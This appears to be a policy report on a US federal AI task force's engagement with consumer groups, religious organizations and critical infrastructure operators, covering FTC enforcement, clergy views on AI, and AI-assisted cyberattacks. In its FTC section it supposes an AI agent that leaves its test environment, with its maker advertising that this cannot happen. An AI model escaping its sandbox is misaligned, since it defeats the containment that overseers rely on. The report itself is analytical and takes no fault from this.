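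- A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. A company that advertised its AI agent as unable to leave a test environment, knowing that it had done so, could fail this test.
- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A chatbot that repeatedly encouraged children to harm themselves could fail this test even if its maker had never said anything false.

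Neither test lets the FTC approve a model before release or decide how capable it may be. The commission can demand documents and testimony before it accuses anyone, and can ask a federal court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. More often it obtains an order that forbids the practice, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's quickest way to win refunds for consumers.

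Ferguson's FTC had already ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children, as part of a study begun in September 2025. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

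A subpoena does not establish that a company broke the law, and Ferguson did not open the investigation on the force's behalf, since it began in the summer, before the force existed. But Ferguson now does both jobs. Ferguson attended the force's meeting with the six companies that had signed the September accord, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the six, so an official whose agency was investigating them was among those agreeing deadlines with them for safety measures.

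Ferguson's presence could help consumers. Without him, the leaders would be an intelligence chief, a Pentagon technologist and the head of the civil service, none of whom has consumer protection as a main duty. His presence also gives companies a reason to take the force's requests seriously, and the FTC may be able to give the voluntary promises some legal force. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls, the claim could be deceptive under Section 5. Kupor and other officials have made a related argument to Curi about investors, saying that audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law.

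The opposing case starts with the force's other aim, keeping America ahead. A lawsuit that slowed a leading AI company would work against that aim, and Ferguson would have to bring it while reporting to the White House as a member of the force. The headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, suggests the administration had another reason to hold back. Companies might also offer to cooperate with the force in the hope of gentler treatment by the FTC, and outsiders would struggle to detect such a bargain.

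The FTC has relaxed enforcement for policy reasons before. In December 2025 it withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews, and cited the administration's AI plan. Ferguson had opposed the case from the start as legally unsound, so the plan was not the only reason for the withdrawal. But if politics does influence the FTC's decisions, fewer commissioners are left to object, because Trump fired the two Democrats in March 2025.

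Ferguson's membership probably helps consumers when the force writes recommendations but puts them at some risk when the FTC enforces the law. The FTC could already compel documents from AI companies, so his seat on the force adds little to its investigation. Ferguson could reduce the risk by staying out of the force's dealings with companies under investigation, but he attended the meeting with all six.

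### Contact since October

Searches of the public record up to 6 December 2026 found no meeting, call or correspondence between the force and any consumer or public interest group since 4 October, and no statement by such a group about being on Trump's list. The searches were limited, and private meetings often leave no public trace, so contact may have taken place. FTC staff also routinely deal with consumer groups, which might count as engagement if the force only coordinates agencies' work.

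The AI companies' contact with the force is better documented. Their meeting with the force produced dated commitments, which the White House published on 3 December, and Stan could name the officials who attended. Kupor's early list of people to consult consisted of four industries and did not include consumers either.

If the force consults these groups, it will probably hear objections to policies the administration has already adopted. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some federal money from states that have them. The National Consumers League "wholly opposes" the effort in *Trump's Attempt to Nullify State AI Regulations Is a Disaster for Consumers*, arguing that states have led on protecting consumers from AI. The Consumer Federation of America objected in June to a bill in Congress that would in many cases have stopped states from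 protecting their residents. In November it published a toolkit to help local governments write their own AI policies.

The same order directed the FTC's chairman to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers. In 2026, apparently in response, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems and invited written comments. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed theirs jointly on 31 July, two months before the force existed, so the filing does not count as contact with the force. It shows that an agency led by one of the force's members could take written views on AI from public interest groups and keep a public record of them.

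## Religious organizations

Sixteen months before Trump included religious organizations in the force's mandate, a group of evangelical leaders asked him in an open letter to bring people of faith into AI policy. The letter is the closest known forerunner of this part of the mandate.

### The 2025 evangelical letter

The Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who both had ties to Trump, sent the letter on 21 May 2025. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Moore, who founded a public relations firm, served on an evangelical board during Trump's first campaign.

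*Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), on a website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, calls Trump "the AI President" and cites warnings of mass unemployment and "massive human suffering". The signers want the country to develop AI tools quickly to cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." They do not want America to slow down, and they write of the AI race that "We must win", though not "at any cost".

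Those positions are compatible only if developers can distinguish useful tools from uncontrollable machines before building them, and if America can win the race without such machines. The signers did not explain how to make that distinction. It has become harder to make since 2025, because companies now sell AI agents that work alone for long stretches, and the autonomy that makes these agents useful also makes them harder to supervise.

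Moore and Rodriguez suggested that Trump "convene an advisory council", or use an existing agency or council, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted the effort to involve "people of faith, ethicists, and others" whose main concern was not commercial. Perrigo's report mentions no answer from the White House, but it came out too soon after the letter to show whether the White House would answer. The administration's AI action plan, released two months later, did not create such a council.

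The force gives religious organizations a smaller role than the letter asked for. The signers wanted people of faith to take part in the advisory work, but every known member of the force is a federal official. Religious groups are among the outsiders it is supposed to engage. The signers also wanted advisers without a commercial motive, but Trump's list includes both churches and AI companies.

None of the sources found for this report link the letter to the mandate. Both compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, but Pope Leo XIV and many others make the same comparison, so it is very weak evidence that the letter influenced the mandate. Moore and Rodriguez have access to Trump, so someone in the White House may have remembered their request.

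The letter's political influence comes from a handful of signers, such as Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The number of signatures is a poor measure of its support. The page now lists about 30 names, including a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father", and has a form for adding more.

### The pope and the American bishops

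The Catholic Church has gone further than the evangelical signers in asking for regulation. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution with *Rerum novarum* (1891), an encyclical, or formal papal letter, that defended fair wages and workers' right to organize. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, published in May 2026, called for robust regulation of AI, according to Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026).

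On 28 September, a journalist on Leo's flight home from France asked him whether he feared a catastrophe from AI. He replied that safety concerns deserved to be taken seriously, Scanlon reported. According to the headline of another story from the same Catholic news service, he also said he was not losing sleep over an AI apocalypse. The two remarks are consistent, since a danger can justify precautions without being likely. Trump took a different view in an interview that Time published three days later, saying, "I'm not going to kill a thing based on phony threats."

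The Vatican also disagrees with Trump about international rules. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, its secretary of state, said in mid-September that some countries want to "go it alone" on AI when everyone needs to help set common rules, Crux reported. Trump describes AI as a race that America has to win, and Moore and Rodriguez are closer to his view than to the pope's.

The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) lobbied Congress on the basis of Leo's teaching. On 16 September its Administrative Committee, which acts as its board of directors, met representatives of several technology firms. The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a discussion of misuse, human oversight and how the Church might contribute to "the moral foundation of AI models". The committee created a task force on AI the same day. More than a dozen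 bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for safety guardrails and laws to protect children online.

Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese is in Silicon Valley, chairs the task force. He told the bishops' November assembly that the Church should approach AI with "neither naïve enthusiasm nor unfounded fear", according to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026). The task force plans to train bishops, work with Catholic universities on AI education, and lobby for safeguards. In a video that Crux quotes, Cantú agreed with people who doubt that bishops know much about technology, but said the bishops are "learning quickly".

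The bishops also have some financial influence. In November they approved investment guidelines that rule out companies whose AI fails "to safeguard the dignity of the human person", and other Catholic institutions use the same guidelines. Depending on how strictly the bishops read that phrase, the guidelines could exclude most large technology companies or none.

### Where believers agree and differ

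The bishops argue mainly from the Catholic teaching that people have dignity because God made them in his image, so no advance in AI can reduce it. If dignity came from intelligence, a more intelligent machine would seem to have more of it. Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, also start from the premise that people have worth because they are made in God's image. *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which their public policy agency published in 2019, denies that AI could ever equal a human being in worth.

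The premise leaves many policy questions open. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans could be neglecting patients or giving doctors more time with them. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist who advises the bishops' task force, told the Associated Press that he wants to keep people at the center of health care even where AI improves outcomes. This matters in practice for the Church because Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven US patients each day.

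The Catholic bishops and the evangelical signers share a concern about the loss of work itself, not just wages. The signers overstated their case when they wrote that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world in which nobody needs to work. Genesis presents hard toil as a punishment, and a believer could welcome machines that left more time for family and worship. But in Genesis, God also has Adam tend a garden before the punishment, and Pope John Paul II argued in *Laborem exercens* (1981) that people develop themselves through work. On this view, a government check could replace a lost wage without replacing everything the job provided. The bishops' requests are more modest. They want to monitor AI's effects on jobs and encourage companies to support workers displaced by automation.

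Religious groups and the administration could probably agree most easily on protecting children. Believers can object to a chatbot that encourages self-harm without having a theory of machine intelligence, and the FTC was already studying companion chatbots.

Idolatry is harder to turn into policy. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 document on AI, argues that people who put a machine in God's place are worshipping something they made themselves. It says AI could be "even more seductive than traditional idols" because, unlike a statue, it can speak or seem to. The First Amendment would prevent the government from banning the worship of a chatbot. The force could still ask whether companies should let chatbots claim spiritual authority, particularly with lonely or ill users, a question close to ordinary consumer protection.

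Many religious leaders also object to letting machines decide whom to kill. Axios (2026) reported in April that 20 of them had told congressional leaders in a letter that this decision "must never be delegated to a machine." They criticized a Pentagon policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, because the phrase is vague and the secretary of defense can change the policy without Congress. The 2019 evangelical statement is more permissive. It accepts AI in war because it might save lives, but says that lethal action needs "human oversight or review" and that people remain morally responsible for it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sits on the force, so at least one member could act on these objections.

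Southern Baptists are hard to place in the dispute over how fast to develop AI. At their 2023 annual meeting, they resolved to "proactively engage and shape" new technologies and urged government and industry leaders to develop AI with great care, which would be compatible with fast or slow development. Moore was more explicit, telling The Christian Post that America had to "move faster than any country in the world" but that careless development could be dangerous. He calls himself an "AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist", according to AM 860 The Answer's *Evangelical Leaders Call on Trump to Lead with Godly Wisdom*.

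Mainline Protestants, the older and often more liberal denominations such as Episcopalians and Presbyterians, held an AI and Church Summit in August 2026. Many of their churches belong to the World Council of Churches, as do several historically Black denominations, including the African Methodist Episcopal Church. In 2023, the council's central committee called on governments to regulate AI. The council is international, so its position is only a rough guide to its American members' views, and pastors in neighborhoods beside data centers may care more about air pollution than about superintelligence.

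In January 2023 a representative of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which a Vatican academy had launched three years earlier with Microsoft, IBM and others. Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. The signers endorsed principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. These are broad enough for almost any faith or company to accept, so the agreement is a poor guide to how the same leaders would vote on a particular bill.

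### AI companies' meetings with clergy

AI companies have approached religious leaders. Around the end of April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI joined religious groups at the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had also consulted religious and ethics leaders on the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), an Associated Press story published by KSL NewsRadio, calls this an about-face for Silicon Valley, which had long been skeptical of organized religion.

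The companies have a practical reason to consult clergy, who have long experience talking with people who are grieving, considering an abortion or losing their faith. Developers have to decide how a chatbot responds to such users. But advocates of AI regulation and safety are skeptical of the meetings. A company chooses whom to consult and which advice to adopt, and it can take advice on its model's character while still opposing a law that would make it liable for harm the model causes.

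The bishops seem aware of this, since they met the companies and lobbied Congress on the same day. None of these meetings counts as engagement by the force. Those with known dates took place before Trump announced the force, and the companies are among the groups that the government is supposed to engage.

### The White House Faith Office

The government already had an office for talking to religious groups. Trump created the White House Faith Office by executive order in February 2025 and put Paula White, a televangelist and his longtime spiritual adviser, in charge (Kemp, 2025). The order directs the office to consult faith and community leaders, identified by it and other White House offices, on subjects such as religious liberty, adoption, education and addiction. The order does not list AI as a subject, but does not prevent the office from raising it.

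The White House therefore chooses whom to invite, and no denomination is guaranteed a place. President Barack Obama's advisory council on faith-based partnerships was more formal. It had up to 25 members from evangelical, Catholic, Black Protestant, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and other communities, and it published its recommendations in 2010. Moore and Rodriguez's proposal for AI resembled that council more than it did the Faith Office.

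A visit by a dozen Catholic bishops on 22 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterms, shows how the current system can work. Bishops who attended said the Faith Office had invited them, according to EWTN News' *Bishop Joensen says Trump meeting ‘exploited’ for politics, while others clarify backstory* (2026). The Pillar's *Trump meeting with bishops organized by Heritage Foundation official* (2026) cites several sources close to the meeting who said an official at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had organized it. Both accounts can be true if the official suggested or gathered the guests and the office sent the invitations.

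The bishops spent 90 minutes with White House domestic policy staff and advisers. Staff then took them to the Oval Office, where, Archbishop Jeffrey Grob of Milwaukee said, "We were then directed to stand behind him and pray." Groups of evangelical pastors had posed with Trump in the same way, according to *Catholic bishops take heat for praying over Trump* (Wingfield, 2026). Grob said the White House posted photos and a video without the bishops' consent, and he publicly apologized for his part in what became a "political photo opportunity". The video had more than 1.8 million views on X within days, according to *Why Catholic Bishops Are Apologizing Over 'Exploited' Trump Meeting* (Ventura, 2026).

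Archbishop James Golka of Denver, who also attended, reacted differently from Grob. He confirmed the visit that day and said he held to the bishops' teaching that the Church "cannot champion any candidate or party", Scanlon (2026) reported in *Trump meeting with a dozen bishops underscores major policy tensions*. The bishops' conference, which speaks for the bishops on AI and had created an AI task force five weeks earlier, had no role in the meeting with Trump, its spokesperson told Scanlon.

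The 90 minutes with policy staff may have been a real exchange of views, despite the publicity about the prayer. But the visit also shows a risk for clergy whom the force might invite to discuss AI. A photograph could suggest that they approved of a policy they had come to criticize.

### Why the force might want to hear from them

Trump gave no reason for naming religious organizations in the passages that reporters quoted, so every explanation is an inference.

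One possible reason for including religious groups is that officials wanted moral advice. The best evidence is a May 2025 New York Times interview with Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic whom the Washington Examiner lists as a member of the force. Vance said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring, and that he thought the Church was. But he said this more than a year before the force existed, and nobody has reported that he helped write Trump's list. The list also leaves out ethicists, whom the evangelical letter had named alongside people of faith and whom an administration mainly interested in moral expertise might have included.

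Another explanation is that churches, synagogues and mosques can reach people the government cannot. About three in ten Americans attend services weekly or almost weekly, according to Gallup, and a pastor's warning about cloned voices may persuade an older congregant who would ignore a notice from the FTC. AI safety advocates already try to reach people this way. *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes clergy as "trusted voices" and sets out a pilot project with evangelical churches in Southern California. The Future of Life Institute, which helped publicize the evangelical letter, supports the project, according to *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

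Officials could use religious groups' reach to teach people to spot fraud, to learn what congregations fear, or to promote AI. Promotion is a real possibility given Scott Kupor's remark that the administration had to show Americans that "this is good."

A third explanation is electoral. About eight in ten white evangelical voters backed Trump in 2024, and Wingfield calls evangelicals Trump's largest single source of support. Catholics are much more divided. Listening to pastors would have been one way to reassure worried supporters before the midterms. The bishops' visit is evidence that the White House was willing to use religious guests for publicity at the time, but it is not direct evidence about the mandate because the visit concerned other subjects.

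Trump might also have been answering the pope, who spoke about safety six days before the post. The timing is suggestive, but much else happened in those six days, including the September accord, and Trump did not mention the pope in the quoted passages. There is also no record of an early call to the bishops' new task force, which would have been an easy way to start answering Catholic criticism.

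Reach seems the most likely of these explanations, because it also explains why the list includes consumer groups and infrastructure companies, which deal with the public far more than an intelligence agency does. Electoral ties may well have helped. The timing of the force's consultations could provide better evidence. Officials who wanted moral advice would ask for it before the force's report is due in February 2027, while officials who mainly wanted reach could brief clergy after deciding.

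### Objections to religious outreach

The most obvious worry is that officials may favor religious groups friendly to the administration. The United States has more than 350,000 congregations, so officials have to choose which to meet. Evangelicals who want America to win the AI race would be more receptive to the force than bishops who want binding rules. If the force met only those evangelicals, it could truthfully report that it had engaged religious organizations while missing most of the disagreement among them.

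Officials could fairly defend any one meeting by saying that no meeting can represent every faith, and that they also meet some businesses and not others. That defense is weak when their meetings repeatedly leave out the same groups. A request for written comments would at least be open to a small mosque or a rural Black church.

Listening to clergy about AI is very unlikely to violate the First Amendment, though some people object to the government seeking religious advice on the subject at all. Religious citizens have the same right as anyone else to petition the government, and ministers played a major part in the civil rights movement. The First Amendment does bar the government from establishing a religion, and the Supreme Court held in *Larson v. Valente* (1982) that officials may not prefer one denomination over another. The constitutional risk would be greater if officials gave one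 tradition a formal role in making decisions, or adopted a rule that had only a theological justification.

A court might never hear a complaint about favoritism in the Force's meetings with religious groups. In *Hein v. Freedom From Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers challenged conferences that President George W. Bush's administration had held to promote its faith-based initiative. The Supreme Court ruled that paying taxes did not give them the right to sue over spending that Congress had not specifically authorized. Someone excluded from a meeting might have a better claim than a taxpayer, but would still have to show a concrete injury. In practice, the main check on favoritism would be publicity about who was invited.

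Religious leaders who hope for another invitation may soften their criticism, while those who refuse to attend leave the discussion to others. They could reduce the risk of attending by agreeing on an agenda in advance, asking for a ban on cameras and publishing their requests. The bishops' conference already publishes its position on AI, so officials could not easily claim its support for a policy it opposes.

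### Contact since 4 October

As with consumer groups, a limited search of the public record up to 6 December 2026 found no meeting, call or correspondence between the force and a religious organization, though private contact is possible. The force's three committees might also deal with religious groups as providers of critical infrastructure, for example by discussing cyberattacks with a Catholic hospital.

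The bishops' visit of 22 October comes closest to the engagement with religious groups that the mandate calls for, but it does not qualify on the available evidence. The subjects were religious freedom, school choice, visas for religious workers and "life policy", according to EWTN News' *Catholic bishops pray with President Trump* (2026). Grob had also expected to discuss immigration enforcement and human dignity. None of these accounts mentions AI or lists a member of the force among those present. If the bishops raised AI with the policy staff, the visit might count as engagement on the literal reading of the mandate, since the Faith Office is part of the government.

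In November the Associated Press reported that the bishops had been meeting "political leaders" as well as technology executives to discuss AI. The report did not name the politicians or mention the Super Intelligence Force. Cantú told the assembly that the task force would help lobby lawmakers, who, unlike the Super Intelligence Force, can pass the binding rules the bishops want.

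## Critical infrastructure providers

The federal government wants infrastructure operators to secure their facilities, a job it does not need churches or consumer groups to do. If hackers are about to attack a water plant, only the people who run the plant can secure it, and they rarely work for the federal government.

### What the law covers

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, public health or safety. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 divides them into 16 sectors: energy; water and wastewater; dams; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; chemicals; critical manufacturing; the defense industrial base; food and agriculture; health care and public health; emergency services; government services and facilities; financial services;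 communications; information technology; transportation; and commercial facilities, such as stadiums and shopping malls. Each sector has at least one federal agency as its main contact.

Trump's phrase therefore covers JPMorgan Chase, a village water department and a baseball stadium. Officials' frequent claim that private companies own 85% of critical infrastructure is hard to trace to an actual count. Ownership varies a lot by sector. Companies with shareholders serve roughly 70% of electricity customers, while local governments own the systems that supply most Americans with water.

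The federal government can force some operators to protect themselves, such as those on the high-voltage grid, who must meet mandatory cybersecurity standards. Most water systems have no such requirement. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and two water associations sued. In sectors like this, federal warnings help only if operators choose to act on them.

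### AI-assisted attacks

The most likely reason Trump named infrastructure providers is the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. This explanation is better supported than any for the other groups outside the AI industry. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came close to confirming it five days before the post. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) quotes him saying at a telecommunications industry event that "the Mythos moment" in the spring had "crystallized" the administration's work since then.

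Cairncross meant Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In April 2026 the company restricted access to it, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through its Project Glasswing program, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

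That distinction matters for infrastructure, where old equipment often runs with known flaws. A model that is good at exploiting flaws puts those systems at greater risk even if it never discovers a new one. Glasswing would help a small water utility mostly indirectly, when a software supplier fixes a product and the utility installs the fix.

By September the FBI was seeing "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by both criminals and governments, according to Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director of its cyber division. He told CyberScoop, "I don't think we've hit the crest yet."

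Two official warnings followed the announcement of the force. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). On 5 December the FBI said attackers had used AI against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" since at least October. The same week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps operators defend themselves, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

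These warnings came too late to explain Trump's list, though they suggest the worry was justified. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers, and "numerous" could mean a dozen cases or several hundred. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. If that is right, most operators need help with ordinary maintenance more than they need a new AI policy.

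The FBI's advice takes account of speed. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency published 102 internet addresses and other technical traces that defenders can look for. It also recommended human approval of payments and automatic containment, in which software isolates a suspicious computer without waiting for a person to decide. Automatic containment works well in an office, but in a power station or water plant, isolating the wrong computer could interrupt the service, so engineers there have to decide in advance which machines the software may cut off.

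Fixing flaws quickly has risks too. Between 12 and 17 November at least eight American systems failed, according to *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (The Cipher Brief, 2026). Microsoft 365 went down, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide after a flood of network traffic destabilized aging equipment. Officials attributed most of that month's disruptions to technical problems, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused outages. This is weaker evidence than a public statement, because Linford's newsletter relays another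 outlet's story. But the account is plausible, because AI can find flaws much faster than a bank can test whether each repair breaks something else.

### Operators' own use of AI and electricity

Operators also use AI, and the government wants them to use more. Cairncross said that officials were working to deploy models "throughout sectors as quickly as possible" to secure systems. He also told chief executives to keep track of the AI agents in their own and their suppliers' systems, including who had authorized each agent and what it could access. An agent with enough access to repair a network can usually damage it too. Jonathan Spalter, head of the trade association USTelecom, said at the same event that the effectiveness of AI in critical infrastructure had increased "to a stunning degree" in six months.

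As hospitals and banks come to depend on AI, the AI industry starts to look like infrastructure too. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the designation would give the industry access to federal services and resources. The proposal covers frontier models, data centers and specialized hardware because the group argues that one attack could spread through several industries at once. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments' large existing roles in AI policy are a bureaucratic obstacle. In his post, Trump kept AI companies and infrastructure providers as separate groups, though a company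 such as Google arguably belongs to both.

The two groups' interests can conflict over electricity. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that the share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Besides affecting household bills, data centers can make the grid harder to balance, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment and many data centers can disconnect at once. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power within seconds. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

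Nobody lost power that day, but the incident shows why a utility might want conditions on how a data center connects to the grid. An AI company mostly wants to connect soon. The force could help settle such disputes. However, the officials who know most about the grid work at the Energy Department and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and reporters have not named anyone from either agency as a member.

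### How a warning reaches a utility

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign group plans to attack a type of controller that water plants use to run their pumps. The warning would typically travel like this:

1. **Classified report.** NSA analysts describe the threat in a report that only people with security clearances can read, because its details could reveal how the agency got the messages.
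2. **Declassification.** The agency writes a version that leaves out the source. This is often where a warning loses its value. "A foreign group is interested in water systems" is safe to publish but gives an engineer nothing to do, while the model number of the controller might tell the group that someone was listening.
3. **Federal alert.** CISA publishes the usable details, often together with the FBI and the NSA. If officials know which plants are at risk, they can also call them.
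4. **Distribution through the sector.** The EPA, as the lead agency for water, passes on the alert. So does the industry's information sharing and analysis center, a membership body that collects reports of attacks and circulates them among operators, usually without naming the victim. The sector coordinating council, made up of operators and their trade associations, handles longer-term planning with the government.
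5. **Response.** The utility checks whether it owns the controller, tests the fix and installs it when it can safely stop the pump. Ideally it also reports any sign of a break-in, so that the next warning is better.

Officials can skip most of these steps in an emergency. In November 2023 the FBI alerted the small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that hackers had entered its network. The alert was useful but came nearly a year after the break-in. The security company Dragos later found that the intrusion had lasted more than 300 days and linked it to Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies say works for the Chinese government.

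### Where warnings get stuck

Few utility employees have security clearances. An executive who has one may hear about a threat in a secret briefing but be unable to tell the engineers who would have to fix it. Giving more people clearances helps with planning, but a warning that thousands of utilities have to act on needs to be unclassified.

Small operators, by contrast, may lack the staff to act on alerts. About nine in ten of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, and many have no cybersecurity specialist. The person who reads an alert may also repair the pipes. Sending more alerts would do little good unless someone also helped these operators act on them.

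Operators may also hesitate to report what they find, since a report could end up in a lawsuit or with a regulator. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of threats in approved ways. Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so a utility's lawyers have good reason to be cautious about relying on it.

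The government has also cut the staff who handle these warnings. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. The same year, the Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the information-sharing center for state and local governments, and the center began charging for membership. The local governments that could not afford the fee were probably the ones that most needed the service. Faster attacks make all these delays worse, because an attacker who needs only hours can finish during a week spent waiting for a sentence to be declassified.

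### The end of CIPAC

Operators used to have a protected setting for discussing such problems with the government. The Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 as a legal framework for meetings between officials and the sector councils. The meetings were exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so participants could give joint advice in private. For example, a utility could explain that it had no spare transformers without revealing this to potential attackers.

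The department ended CIPAC in March 2025 with no replacement ready, and in early 2026 it was working on a successor called ANCHOR. The sector councils survived, and companies could still talk to officials one at a time, but joint meetings lost their clearest legal protection. Critics had some reason to dislike CIPAC, because closed meetings also let companies lobby officials in private. Ending it removed that risk, but also the frank discussion.

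In May 2026, operators formed their own body, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that its biggest goal is to change how the nation plans for a major cybersecurity crisis. The alliance can organize companies and speak for them, but it cannot exempt a meeting from federal law. Clayton may be able to. A national security exemption would be much easier to defend for grid engineers discussing weak points than for pastors discussing AI companions.

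### What the June 2026 order requires

Trump's executive order of 2 June had already given several agencies work to do with operators. The text in the Federal Register sets these main tasks:

- By 2 July, CISA was to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, these could include the most capable AI models.
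- By the same date, the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators who volunteered. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which repairs should come first.
- By 1 August, several agencies were to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access. A developer could give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Some could be infrastructure companies.

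The order does not require operators to do anything, and it rules out using its section on frontier models to create a licensing requirement for those models. The Congressional Research Service warned that this voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Yet the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the same analysis.

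Money is the more immediate weakness. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A rural hospital that receives a powerful tool for finding flaws still has to pay someone to repair them. The clearinghouse could help by telling operators which ten of a thousand repairs matter most, which is what the banks seem to have needed in November. A central record of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers, a risk the Congressional Research Service raises about threat data in general.

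The order does not mention the director of national intelligence. Among the force's reported members, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Carter lists, has the clearest link to the order because his department leads the clearinghouse.

Three days later, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, known as NSPM-11, gave Clayton's office a related job. The director and three other officials had 120 days to formalize partnerships with private companies on sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and securing data centers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says the partnerships are for "willing" companies. The deadline fell on 3 October, the day before Trump announced the force, though that may be a coincidence. The partnerships mainly concern the security of AI itself, but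 they mean Clayton's office already had instructions to work with companies on it.

### Whether an intelligence chief should lead this work

The best argument for Clayton is that many of the most valuable warnings start out classified, and the director oversees the agencies that hold them. Clayton could tell those agencies to write a usable public version of each warning from the start, and could settle the dispute if one refused. CISA cannot do that. The director also favors none of the 16 sectors, whereas the Energy Department naturally looks after energy. Clayton, a former financial regulator, has also dealt with large private companies for most of his career.

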